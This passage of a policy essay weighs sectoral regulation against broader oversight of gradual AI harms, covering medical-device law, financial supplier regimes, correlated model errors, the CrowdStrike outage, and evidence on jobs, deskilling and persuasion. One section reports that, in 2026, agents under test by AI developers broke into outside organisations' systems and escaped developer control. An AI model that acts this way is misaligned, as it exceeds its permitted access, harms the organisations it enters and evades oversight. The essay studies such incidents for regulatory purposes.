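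Jedlička accepts that resistance may fail. He notes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that the record of societies escaping earlier technological traps may reflect survivorship bias, because societies that failed to escape would not have survived to study it. He also accepts that some paths could end in the kind of disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues fear, or follow their account for years before a sudden revolt. His critique makes gradual collapse seem less inevitable, but it doesn't make sector regulators seem more adequate, because such a revolt would be another danger that crosses sectors.

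### Sharing data and counting outside effects

Defenders of sectoral oversight could accept that harms interact and still deny that this requires a new kind of regulator. The five inspectors would have found the problem if they had put their plans in one shared file.

Kasirzadeh largely agrees. She proposes a network of bodies that each monitor a sector and share data about emerging patterns, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole financial system. She would add central oversight of advanced AI development, mainly to deal with the separate danger of a sudden catastrophe. She does not oppose sector bodies, since her plan relies heavily on them, but she argues that they need to be connected.

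She says much less about who would act on what the network found. With shared data, the five emergency services would have seen that they were relying on the same 300 people. Somebody would still have had to decide which service should change its plan and who should pay. Five regulators might well settle that in a few meetings, because the shortage is easy to count and each service has an obvious interest in fixing it. They would find it harder to agree on how many doctors should keep writing notes for the sake of the country's general resilience.

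A legislature could instead tell each regulator to count the effects of its decisions on other sectors. In the illustration with ten sectors, a regulator that eliminated the harm in its own sector would think it had prevented 1 unit. It would have prevented 5.5, because its sector was also aggravating the harm in the nine others. A regulator that knew this would accept much stricter rules than one that considered only its own sector. Uniform caps of about 0.48 instead of 1 would bring the total back down to 10.

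American regulators have done something like this for climate change. In 2010, a group of federal agencies published a common estimate of the damage from emitting a ton of carbon dioxide, about $21. The Department of Energy, which understood refrigerators, still set their efficiency standards, but it could then include that damage even though its job was to save energy.

This is probably the best reply that defenders of the sectoral approach have, and it weakens the claim that gradual risk must escape every regulator with a limited remit. But the Department of Energy did not work out the carbon dioxide figure alone. An interagency group produced the estimate, and later administrations raised it, cut it and withdrew it. For AI, somebody would likewise have to estimate how much a loss of skill in schools worsens the loss of skill in hospitals, and revise the estimate as the technology changed.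 That would be harder than for carbon dioxide, which is measured in tons, because nobody has a unit for lost judgement. Regulators told to count it could easily end up mentioning it in a report that no one reads.

### Knowing when to act

A systemic overseer would have similar difficulty deciding when to intervene. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring, among other things, AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the complexity of new laws. These measures might reveal a trend, but if AI made 30 per cent of large companies' important decisions, nobody could say whether that was harmless or whether it was almost too late to intervene. Kulveit and colleagues list as open questions where any tipping points lie and how to tell useful assistance from a harmful loss of human influence.

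An overseer with broad powers and no threshold for using them could itself do a lot of damage. It might ban useful products because of a vague worry, or wait for certainty and never act. Companies would also struggle to challenge its decisions in court, because judges would have no standard to apply. Financial stability authorities face a milder form of this problem.

For some dangers, the overseer does not need to predict a tipping point, much as the N-1 rule means grid operators do not need to predict which line will fail next. It could require essential services to show that they can run for a week without their main AI model, and test all of them on the same day. That would have exposed the shortage of call handlers. Regular tests would also give some indication of whether doctors could still write notes, but they would reveal very little about a gradual loss of political influence.

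### A weakened state

Kulveit and colleagues' argument about the state raises a deeper problem for a systemic overseer, which would itself be a government body. If AI makes governments less dependent on their citizens, it could make the overseer less responsive to them too, however wide its remit. The overseer would also probably need AI to make sense of so much information. Kulveit and colleagues warn that oversight boards might stay in place but lose real control, because people could review AI systems' decisions only with help from more AI.

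This counts against developer-level regulation and horizontal laws as much as against systemic oversight, because governments would have to enforce all of them. Sector regulators have no advantage here, since they are also part of the state. Several bodies with separate budgets and staff might provide some protection because they would be less likely to fail together, but they might all buy their AI from the same supplier.

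Kulveit and colleagues write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. They expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because companies and countries would have growing reasons to evade them. If their account of the state is correct, a government that wants an overseer that can oppose it should create one while it still needs its citizens' taxes and labour.

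## Whether sector powers reach general-purpose models

A government considering a new AI regulator should first find out how far its existing regulators can act. Defenders of sectoral oversight assume that wherever AI does harm, some authority has the power to act or could easily get it. In medicine, even the basic definition of a medical product poses a problem for this assumption.

### A chatbot that is not a medical device

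American law classifies software as a medical device largely by the purpose it is sold for, rather than by what it can do. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026) explains that a product is a medical device if it is "intended for use" in diagnosing, treating or preventing disease.

Software is a medical device only if it has a medical purpose. An app sold to tell people whether a cough needs antibiotics would probably qualify, and the company selling it would have to satisfy the FDA. A general-purpose chatbot may give the same answer, but its developer sells it for writing letters, fixing code and whatever else customers think of, and warns them not to treat it as a doctor. The chatbot is therefore not a medical device, even if its answer is bad.

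Defining a device by its maker's intended purpose keeps the FDA from having to review every search engine or encyclopaedia that somebody uses for a medical purpose. British and European law also start from the maker's purpose. Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, calls intended purpose a core principle of device regulation in its *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report*. In the EU, a maker must identify and control a device's risks in light of the medical purpose it has claimed. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that general capabilities undermine this process, because a model adapted to one medical task can still do many others.

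Developers of general-purpose models say that nobody should use them for clinical decisions, yet the public increasingly does, according to *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. Telling a model not to give medical advice may not work either. In *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) instructed two popular language models to follow the FDA's rules for software that is not a medical device. The models still readily gave device-like advice across a range of scenarios. Newer models may follow such instructions better.

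In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which draws on medical records that users upload. The company says the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Writing for the Petrie-Flom Center, a student fellow and a law student argue that this disclaimer should not settle whether the FDA can regulate the product. The FDA can infer a maker's intent from other evidence, including the product's design and the maker's knowledge of how customers use it. They argue that diagnosis is an intended use if OpenAI knows that people seek diagnoses and builds nothing to prevent it.

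That reading is plausible, but it may be too broad. Every developer of a general chatbot knows that some users ask about their symptoms, so the same reasoning could classify all general chatbots as medical devices. The reading also leaves the decision to the FDA, which had not regulated such chatbots when the two students wrote in May.

Software that advises doctors has its own exemption from device regulation, which under FDA guidance updated in 2026 requires, among other conditions, that the doctor can independently review the basis for each recommendation. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* argues that language models fail this condition, because a model's explanation of its advice is just more output and need not reflect how it reached the advice. On that view, a language model sold for diagnosis is a device, while a general chatbot that a doctor consults on her phone is not. If so, the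 law gives companies a reason to claim less for their products. *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market* (Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert, 2025) reports that companies have nonetheless begun selling health applications built on language models.

Congress could close this gap by defining a device partly by its foreseeable use, a test the EU applied in its ban on AI-made sexual images. An FDA with power over a chatbot's medical answers would still be a health regulator, so the gap is not inherent in sectoral oversight. But the regulators of legal advice, investment advice and schooling could ask for the same power. If they got it, a developer would have to satisfy all of them with one model, and a change made for the health regulator might make the model worse at teaching algebra.

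### What the FDA and the Senate propose

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The agency asked for comments and did not propose any rules. The paper's web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, says the paper does not address whether the agency would need new legal powers.

The FDA also did not say which AI functions count as devices. In *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the law firm Covington considers that question critically important for many developers. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices through FDA review, quotes the principle behind the agency's discussion paper: the FDA "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates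 medical devices."

Under fairly detailed proposals for products that are devices, the FDA would place each function on a grid according to how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Independence ranges from giving general information to treating a patient without supervision. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy would rank low on the grid, while telling someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital would rank high, even though both are only advice. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not move a product down the grid.

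The agency would then test the device somewhat as medical schools test doctors, who also never face every possible case before they qualify. It would start with a large set of test questions and simulated conversations to check, for example, whether the device recognises an emergency, signals uncertainty and stays within its role. The maker would next confirm the results in more realistic conditions. It might run the device on past cases, run it alongside hospital staff who cannot see its answers, or conduct a full clinical trial. These tests partly supply the agreed endpoint that general-purpose models lack, but only because the device has a stated medical role.

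The FDA also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy whose clients would save money, strongly favours this because early studies are expensive and capture only one version of a model. The argument is reasonable for a product that changes often, but less convincing if monitoring depends on users noticing errors they are not qualified to spot.

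The paper is weakest on the company that develops the underlying model. If a software firm builds a diagnostic tool on another company's model, the firm must prove that the finished tool is safe. The model's developer could voluntarily give the FDA confidential information about its training data, known failures and plans for updates, which the firm could cite, but the FDA acknowledged that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" this information. It also asked how a firm should cope when the developer changes the model without warning. The statutory definition of a device includes its components, so the agency may have a basis for requiring more of developers, but it has traditionally held the maker of the finished device responsible for the parts.

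Commenters disagreed over who should be responsible for safety. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, health-care providers and companies sent in hundreds of responses. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups wanted technology companies to be responsible because the devices' makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported the grid in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) but insisted that "device" should not cover tools outside the statutory definition, which would leave the regulatory status of general chatbots unchanged.

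A final policy could be a long way off. Covington notes that the FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance came years later.

The Senate health committee's Republican chairman, Bill Cassidy, has released a draft bill, the PATIENT AI Act. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, it would divide AI health products between the FDA and the office that oversees health information technology, with stricter scrutiny for riskier products. It would also let the FDA review software changes on a rolling basis. A clearer boundary between the two agencies would help the maker of the clinic's note-drafting software, whose status is uncertain. It would do little about a chatbot that falls under neither agency because nobody sells it as a health product. Cassidy took comments until 1 December, and his party loses control of the Senate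 in January.

A House bill, the Doctors Not AI Act, shows that a sector rule can limit how AI is used without regulating the developer. Insurers could use AI to process claims, but only a qualified clinician who had independently assessed the case could refuse treatment as medically unnecessary. The rule would apply equally to a specialised model, a general chatbot or a spreadsheet. It would work because the insurer is already a regulated company making an identifiable decision. No such company or decision is involved when a patient consults a chatbot at home.

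### Fields without a regulator

Some uses of AI fall outside every sector regulator's remit because they occur in fields that have no regulator. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, examined this problem in *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) and commissioned a legal analysis from AWO, a data rights firm. AWO worked through hypothetical cases, including software that manages shift workers, biometric checks on mortgage applicants, and a chatbot that advises benefit claimants. It considered whether the law would require an organisation to address the risks in advance, whether a regulator could enforce this, and whether an injured person could realistically get redress. It concluded that data protection and equality law often failed to protect people or give them a practical remedy.

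The institute also looked for fields that no regulator fully covers. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, summarising the report, lists recruitment, much of education and policing, benefits administration in central government, and parts of the private sector such as retail. Economy-wide regulators, such as the data protection authority, can act in these fields but lack the resources to cover them all. Equality law protects only certain characteristics, such as race, sex and disability, so it may not help an applicant whom a model rejects for an unrelated, arbitrary reason.

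A few hypothetical cases cannot show how often people go unprotected. The law has also changed since 2023, and some of the changes have weakened protections. The institute had opposed a bill to relax the rules on automated decisions, and in 2025 Parliament passed a successor that relaxed them.

The institute also objected that British law leaves responsibility with the users of AI rather than its developers, an objection the parliamentary committee repeated in 2026. *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom* notes that the government had admitted in its 2023 white paper that it was "not yet clear" how responsibility should be divided along the supply chain. The same article notes that territory complicates oversight, because health and education are largely matters for the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, while data protection belongs to the UK government.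 The algebra tutor could therefore face different education authorities in Edinburgh and London but the same data protection authority.

Parliament could close most of these gaps by creating a recruitment inspectorate or giving the schools inspectorate power over educational software. The institute preferred cross-sector remedies, including an AI ombudsman and mandatory minimum rules for every business that uses AI. These may be cheaper than founding a regulator for every unregulated field, but a lower cost would not show that sectoral oversight is structurally insufficient.

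Official evidence about regulators' capacity is patchier. In early 2024, the British government asked a group of regulators to explain how they would handle AI and what skills they had. The regulators were describing themselves, so their answers are weaker evidence than an audit would be. In May, a House of Commons committee judged that the £10 million the government had offered to strengthen regulators was not enough.

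In 2025, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined AI oversight in finance. It found that the regulator of credit unions, which are lenders owned by their members, had no power to examine the technology companies that serve them. Banking regulators can examine the same kind of supplier to banks, so the credit union regulator's lack of this power is clearly a gap. The office first asked Congress to fix this in 2015.

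### How financial supervisors reach technology suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, is the most developed example of a sector regulator's power over suppliers. Banks, insurers and other financial firms must keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. The three European authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets use the registers to find suppliers whose failure would disrupt many firms, especially if the firms could not easily switch. They can designate such a supplier as critical, and one of the three then becomes its lead overseer.

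The lead overseer can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes. If the supplier withholds information or blocks an inspection, the overseer can fine it up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day it refuses, for up to six months. The supplier can reject the recommendations but must explain why. As a last resort, national supervisors can order financial firms to stop using the supplier. The prospect of losing insurance customers gives a technology company a reason to take an insurance authority's views seriously.

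The authorities' first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle, SAP and Bloomberg. It did not include OpenAI, Anthropic or any other company whose main business is developing AI models. But Google and Microsoft also develop models, and the big cloud services sell access to other companies' models, so a bank that gets its model through a designated cloud service already has some protection.

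Britain has a similar regime for "critical third parties", with rules in force since January 2025. The Treasury designates a supplier if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England and the financial regulators can then set rules for the supplier, investigate it and restrict the services it provides to financial firms. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not designated any suppliers, and urged it to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year.

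These regimes show that a sector regulator can oversee a supplier outside its sector. A legislature could give health and education authorities the same power. But the existing regimes have a narrow purpose. DORA concerns whether services stay secure and keep running, so the lead overseer can examine what would happen if a model went down, but not whether the model treats loan applicants fairly.

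DORA might help with one slow harm, the loss of staff skills. Financial firms must make and test plans for leaving any supplier that supports a critical function. A supervisor could use this duty to check whether a bank that no longer trains loan officers could still make loans without its model. The duty does not depend on the technology, though the law's drafters probably had data centres in mind.

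The main weakness is that each authority measures only its own sector's dependence. A model that did a tenth of the essential work in each of ten sectors might not be critical enough for any one authority to designate its developer, even though its failure would affect all ten at once. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would extend the idea by letting regulators in fields such as energy, transport and health designate critical suppliers. This would put more suppliers under supervision, but somebody would still have to look across sectors for suppliers that were nearly critical in all of them.

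### When every firm makes the same mistake

Shared models create a subtler problem than a breakdown. Suppose five firms each use automated screening that wrongly rejects a fifth of good job applicants, and a good applicant applies to all five. If the firms' systems make mistakes independently, the chance that all five reject her is 0.2<sup>5</sup>, or about 1 in 3,000. If all five use the same system and it always judges her the same way, the chance is 1 in 5. In both cases, an inspector who visits any one of the firms will find that it wrongly rejects a fifth of good applicants.

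Real systems fall somewhere between these extremes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a task in which models screened CVs. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. With four possible answers, random mistakes would match a third of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. If a bank and a hospital deliberately choose different suppliers, their systems' mistakes may therefore be less independent than they expect.

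*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared commercial systems for interpreting text, speech and images on 11 datasets, and repeatedly found people whom every available system got wrong. These shared failures rarely became less common when individual systems improved, so a regulator that saw error rates fall at every firm could miss a group of people for whom nothing had changed.

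Two firms that use the same model may still reject different applicants if they give it very different instructions. In experiments by Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), systems that shared training data consistently failed more of the same people, but the effect of sharing a general-purpose model depended on how each user adapted it.

Economic theory is also divided on the overall harm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that firms can each gain accuracy by adopting the same algorithm and still make worse hires as a group, because they lose the benefit of independent opinions. Peng and Garg (2024) modelled a large job market and also found that a shared algorithm tends to select weaker applicants. But hired applicants were more likely to get their first choice, and those who could send many applications had less of an advantage. Both results come from mathematical models. In practice,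 employers also use interviews and references, which would make their decisions somewhat less correlated.

Within one sector, a regulator could detect the problem if it had the right data. A financial supervisor could collect loan decisions from every bank and look for people they all refuse. It would need wider powers to demand records, but its remit would still be finance.

If someone applies for jobs at a hospital, a bank and a supermarket, no single sector regulator covers all three. A health regulator with every hospital's records still wouldn't know that the bank and the supermarket had rejected her. Finding out would require records from every kind of employer, which an equality or employment authority might have. Sector regulators have this gap because each covers only one sector, but closing it does not necessarily require a new agency, since many countries already have equality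 or employment authorities.

### CrowdStrike and one faulty update

The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 is the clearest recent example of a common-mode failure across sectors. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent a faulty configuration file to customers' Windows computers, which crashed and could not restart normally. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines one by one. Microsoft estimated that the fault affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but the damage was large because so many of CrowdStrike's customers ran essential services.

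Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, including about 7,000 by Delta over five days. Parametrix, a company that insures against cloud outages, estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. Health-care companies lost the most, about $1.9 billion, followed by banks with about $1.15 billion.

Tully and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on hospitals by checking which internet-connected services had stopped responding. They detected disruption at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals. Of the 1,098 services affected, 239 directly involved patient care. CrowdStrike objected that the researchers had not confirmed which hospitals were running its software, so some of the disruption may have had other causes.

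The fault in CrowdStrike's file had nothing to do with AI, but a developer can also update a shared model for every customer at once. Some of the resulting errors would be harder to notice than a computer that won't start. For example, if a model began leaving allergies out of patients' notes, the notes would still look tidy.

Aviation and banking regulators could have required airlines and banks to be able to operate without any one security product. This would have limited the damage, but every firm would have needed a separate backup. It would have been far cheaper to send the update to a small group of customers first, and CrowdStrike later adopted staged releases of this kind for such files. Any regulator with power over the company could have required staged releases earlier, and hospitals would have benefited even if the order had come from a banking regulator.

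This favours the defenders of sectoral oversight, since one sector's power over a supplier can protect everyone, but only if that regulator recognises the supplier as important. CrowdStrike was not among the 19 companies on DORA's first list, which the authorities drew up more than a year after the outage. Firms can replace security software more easily than a cloud service, which may justify the omission, but even a supplier that firms could replace within six months can bring down thousands of organisations in one morning.

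### Agents that entered other organisations' systems

In 2026 several AI developers disclosed that agents they were testing or training had entered outside organisations' computer systems. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks without constant human supervision. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* describes the agents as having escaped their developers' control. According to Baker Botts, the incidents disclosed by early November had not caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.

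It is hard to name a sector regulator that could have acted beforehand. Financial and energy regulators can make banks and power companies defend their systems, which helps against both human intruders and AI agents. But an agent can break into any organisation on the internet, including many whose security no regulator inspects. The danger came from inside the developers' own operations. The agents were not yet products and had no customers or intended use, so a regulator whose powers begin when a company sells something would have had no occasion to examine them.

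Other authorities had little more power to act. Police and consumer-protection agencies generally act after an intrusion, and criminal law on hacking usually requires intent. The EU AI Act mostly excludes testing and development before a model goes on the market, although developers that sign its Code of Practice agree to manage serious risks throughout a model's life. President Trump's executive order, issued weeks before the summer's disclosures, ruled out requiring companies to get government clearance before they develop or release models, according to the National Law Review's *Tug of War* (2026). The draft Great American AI Act would have made large developers report critical safety incidents to a federal centre within 24 hours or 15 days, depending on severity. Such reports would have come too late to prevent the first incident, though prompt ones might have helped prevent a second.

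Wider sector powers would close only part of this gap. Legislators could extend security rules to more of the organisations that agents might enter. They could also give the health regulator authority over training runs, but it would have no particular expertise in them, and the next agent might enter a bank, which the health regulator does not oversee. If ten regulators had that authority, they would duplicate each other's inspections of the same laboratory.

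One authority for AI developers could examine how they isolate the agents they are testing and order them to stop if the isolation is poor. Supporters of developer-level regulation would call this a sector regulator for a new sector, and on this point they have the better case. The incidents give less support to systemic oversight, because each began at an identifiable company that could have prevented it. An inspector could have seen the danger without combining evidence from medicine, banking and schools.

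## Whether slow harms are building up across sectors

By late 2026 there was useful data on four possible slow harms from AI: fewer entry-level jobs, loss of professional skill, influence on people's opinions, and many sectors' dependence on the same few suppliers.

Showing that AI caused a change is harder than measuring the change, and showing that the change makes matters worse in other sectors is harder still. Critics of sectoral oversight need to show this effect on other sectors, but almost no research has looked for it.

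| Possible harm | Has anyone measured a change? | Did AI cause it? | Does it worsen harm in other sectors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer jobs for beginners | Yes, in several countries | Disputed | Not shown |
| Loss of skill | Yes, in a few small settings | Yes for some learners, unclear for experienced doctors | Not shown |
| Influence on opinion | Yes, in experiments | Yes, in experiments | Not shown |
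| Dependence on a few suppliers | Yes | Only partly | Shared failures are documented, knock-on harm is not |

### Fewer jobs for beginners

The best-known evidence on jobs comes from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could do. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell about 11 per cent after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, while it grew about 10 per cent in the other three. Relative to employment in the other three, employment in the exposed groups therefore fell about 19 per cent. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

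The gap was 15 per cent a year earlier. It opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI, while employment was flat or rising in those where people mostly use AI as a helper. A general economic slowdown would not obviously produce that pattern. Some economists blame the steep rise in interest rates in 2022, but when Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, their estimate hardly moved.

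Education is harder to rule out as an explanation for young workers' job losses. In a separate calculation, their employment fell 18 percentage points further in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The difference shrinks to 9 points after allowing for the share of college graduates in each occupation, and to 8 points after also allowing for interest rates and remote work. The margin of error around that last figure runs from a fall of about 19 points to a rise of about 3. AI could still be a cause, because language models are probably best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, and allowing for education may therefore remove some of AI's own effect.

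ADP's customers are not typical employers. In a large government survey, the gap between the occupations most and least exposed to AI from 2022 to 2024 was only about 2 points, compared with 13 in the ADP data. The exposed occupations had also boomed early in the pandemic, and 13 of the roughly 30 points they have lost relative to the others since mid-2020 only reversed that boom. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their findings are descriptive and do not establish that AI is the cause.

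Administrative records give some support to the view that slow harms are building up. Tucker's working paper for the US Census Bureau, *You're (not) Hired*, compares combinations of industry and state. In the 20 per cent of these combinations most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell 12 per cent over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because employers hired fewer people.

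The main rival explanation is remote work, which makes beginners harder to supervise and teach. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. They found the two effects hard to separate because AI and remote work affect largely the same office jobs. On its own, high exposure to either predicts a fall of around 5 percentage points in the share of new hires who are junior. When they analysed both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply, often to a level indistinguishable from zero.

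Lambert and Schindler do not rule out large effects of AI on work, and their data stop in 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their method as closely as they could with payroll records and found that exposure to AI still predicted a fall in junior hiring. The disagreement may come from the data, since Lambert and Schindler used online CVs and judged seniority by position, while the payroll analysis used age.

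The relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT's release, which fits remote work better than AI as the cause. The newsletter Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out this timing, but argues that the two causes are connected because remote work broke junior jobs into routine written tasks, which AI could then take over. If so, the decline can't be cleanly attributed to one or the other.

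In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) examined unemployment in June, July and August 2026. They expected any effect of AI to be easiest to detect then, because many graduates look for work in summer and AI had become common in workplaces. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers. It also did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees, even when Fairlie and Wu included people who wanted a job but were not officially unemployed.

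Both American findings could be correct, because a graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop is counted neither in the exposed occupations nor among the unemployed. Fairlie and Wu's result is a good reason to doubt that AI has caused a general crisis for graduates. It is weaker evidence on whether law firms, hospitals and banks are training enough successors.

Evidence from elsewhere is just as mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a British study in which firms with high exposure to AI slowed their hiring, particularly of juniors. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) reviews a German study that found no statistically significant effect on young workers. It also reviews a study of 110 economies in which job advertisements for exposed occupations fell, but not significantly more for juniors than for seniors. *The Capability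 Transfer* (2026) quotes the European Central Bank's view that nobody can yet attribute the pattern among young people to AI or to remote work specifically.

Rost and Stephany also surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms. The managers expected AI to reduce their hiring of both beginners and experienced staff over the next two years, and of beginners significantly more. In an experiment within the survey, managers were about half a point less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI in place of a new recruit when the work needed judgement and knowledge of the context. So firms may give AI the simple work on which beginners used to learn while still wanting people who can do the difficult work. Rost and Stephany ask where those people will come from. The link between hiring and skill is real, but the evidence for a future shortage so far rests on what managers expect.

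No regulator is responsible for the supply of beginners across the economy. A labour ministry can subsidise apprenticeships, and a professional regulator can set training requirements for its own profession, but neither can ordinarily make law firms, hospitals and banks take on more trainees.

### Loss of professional skill

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Hospitals record the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. The rate is an unusually good measure of skill because patients of doctors who find more adenomas develop fewer cancers.

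In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had begun using AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. They looked only at examinations done without AI, and compared the three months before its introduction with the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues suggested that doctors who get used to AI's help may become less attentive without it.

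The doctors may have lost skill, but the study was not a randomised trial of AI's effect on skill. The centres also became much busier. Counting examinations with AI, they did 1,382 in the later period, compared with 795 in the earlier one, and tired or hurried doctors might miss more. Even with AI's help, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of examinations, below the rate before AI arrived. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients could explain that fall, but lost skill would not obviously do so, because AI was helping to spot adenomas. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. A longer comparison, with doctors assigned at random to use AI or not, would be much more convincing.

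The evidence that AI can prevent people from acquiring a skill is stronger. Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand secondary-school pupils in Turkey. Pupils who could use an ordinary chatbot while practising mathematics did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than pupils without one, but 17 per cent worse on a later exam, when they no longer had it. A second version of the chatbot, which gave hints instead of answers, largely removed the harm.

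Shen and Tamkin (2026), researchers working with Anthropic, found something similar among 52 software engineers who had to learn an unfamiliar programming tool. Those with an AI assistant scored 50 per cent on a test of what they had learned, compared with 67 per cent for those without one. The test came soon after the task, so it cannot show how much the engineers who used the assistant would have caught up with more practice.

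Other evidence suggests that people can learn from AI. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents whose software suggested replies. When the software failed, agents who had worked with it for some time still handled customers faster than they had before it was introduced, apparently because they had learned from the suggestions. Whether people gain or lose skill seems to depend on how they use the technology and how the developer designs it, as the hint-giving chatbot also shows.

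An education authority could require schools to use the version that gives hints, and a health regulator could require doctors to do some examinations without AI. Each of these hazards falls within one sector, and that sector's regulator can deal with it by measuring it and acting on the results. None of the studies tested whether a loss of skill in one profession worsens a loss in another. Testing this would take years, because the Turkish pupils would first have to start work in jobs such as medicine or lending.

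### Influence on opinion

AI's power to persuade is much easier to test than its effect on jobs, because researchers can randomly assign people to talk to it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and several at Oxford.

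In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100. They then had a written conversation with a person or an AI system that was trying to change their minds, and rated the statement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

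Coaching did not remove AI's advantage over the debaters. Forty-three of them came back for two four-hour sessions in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They improved slightly, but by too little to rule out chance. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. AI seems to win mainly by supplying more information faster.

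In the last experiment, participants could donate real money to Save the Children, and AI raised more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did. So the effect extends to people's behavior as well as their survey ratings.

These results establish that AI can change people's opinions, a kind of causal evidence that no one has yet produced for jobs, but they do not show that AI is shifting public opinion. The participants had agreed to take part, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Few voters would give a campaign that long, or read several replies of 300 words. The effects also fade. In earlier experiments, also led by Hackenburg, between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate effect remained after a month. If rival parties used equally good systems, much of their influence might cancel out, but a party with a better system would have an advantage unrelated to its policies.

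Responsibility for AI's influence on political opinion is scattered across several bodies. Britain's Electoral Commission oversees campaign spending, and online campaign material must state who is behind it, but a chatbot's answer to a voter's question about immigration is not campaign material. Ofcom's duties concern physical or psychological harm. The AI Security Institute can measure persuasion but cannot give companies orders. In the EU, developers that sign the Code of Practice must assess the risk of harmful manipulation, but a model can also change minds without manipulation, by presenting accurate facts.

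Kulveit and colleagues would expect the most dangerous effects of persuasion to appear elsewhere, for example if companies used it to weaken support for rules that protect workers, but nobody has tested this.

### Dependence on the same suppliers

Many sectors depend on a few technology companies. In July 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Amazon and Microsoft each had between 30 and 40 per cent of the country's cloud infrastructure market, and that fewer than 1 per cent of customers switched supplier each year. When the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed financial firms in 2024, the top three cloud providers accounted for 73 per cent of all the cloud providers firms named, and the top three model providers for 44 per cent of the model providers named.

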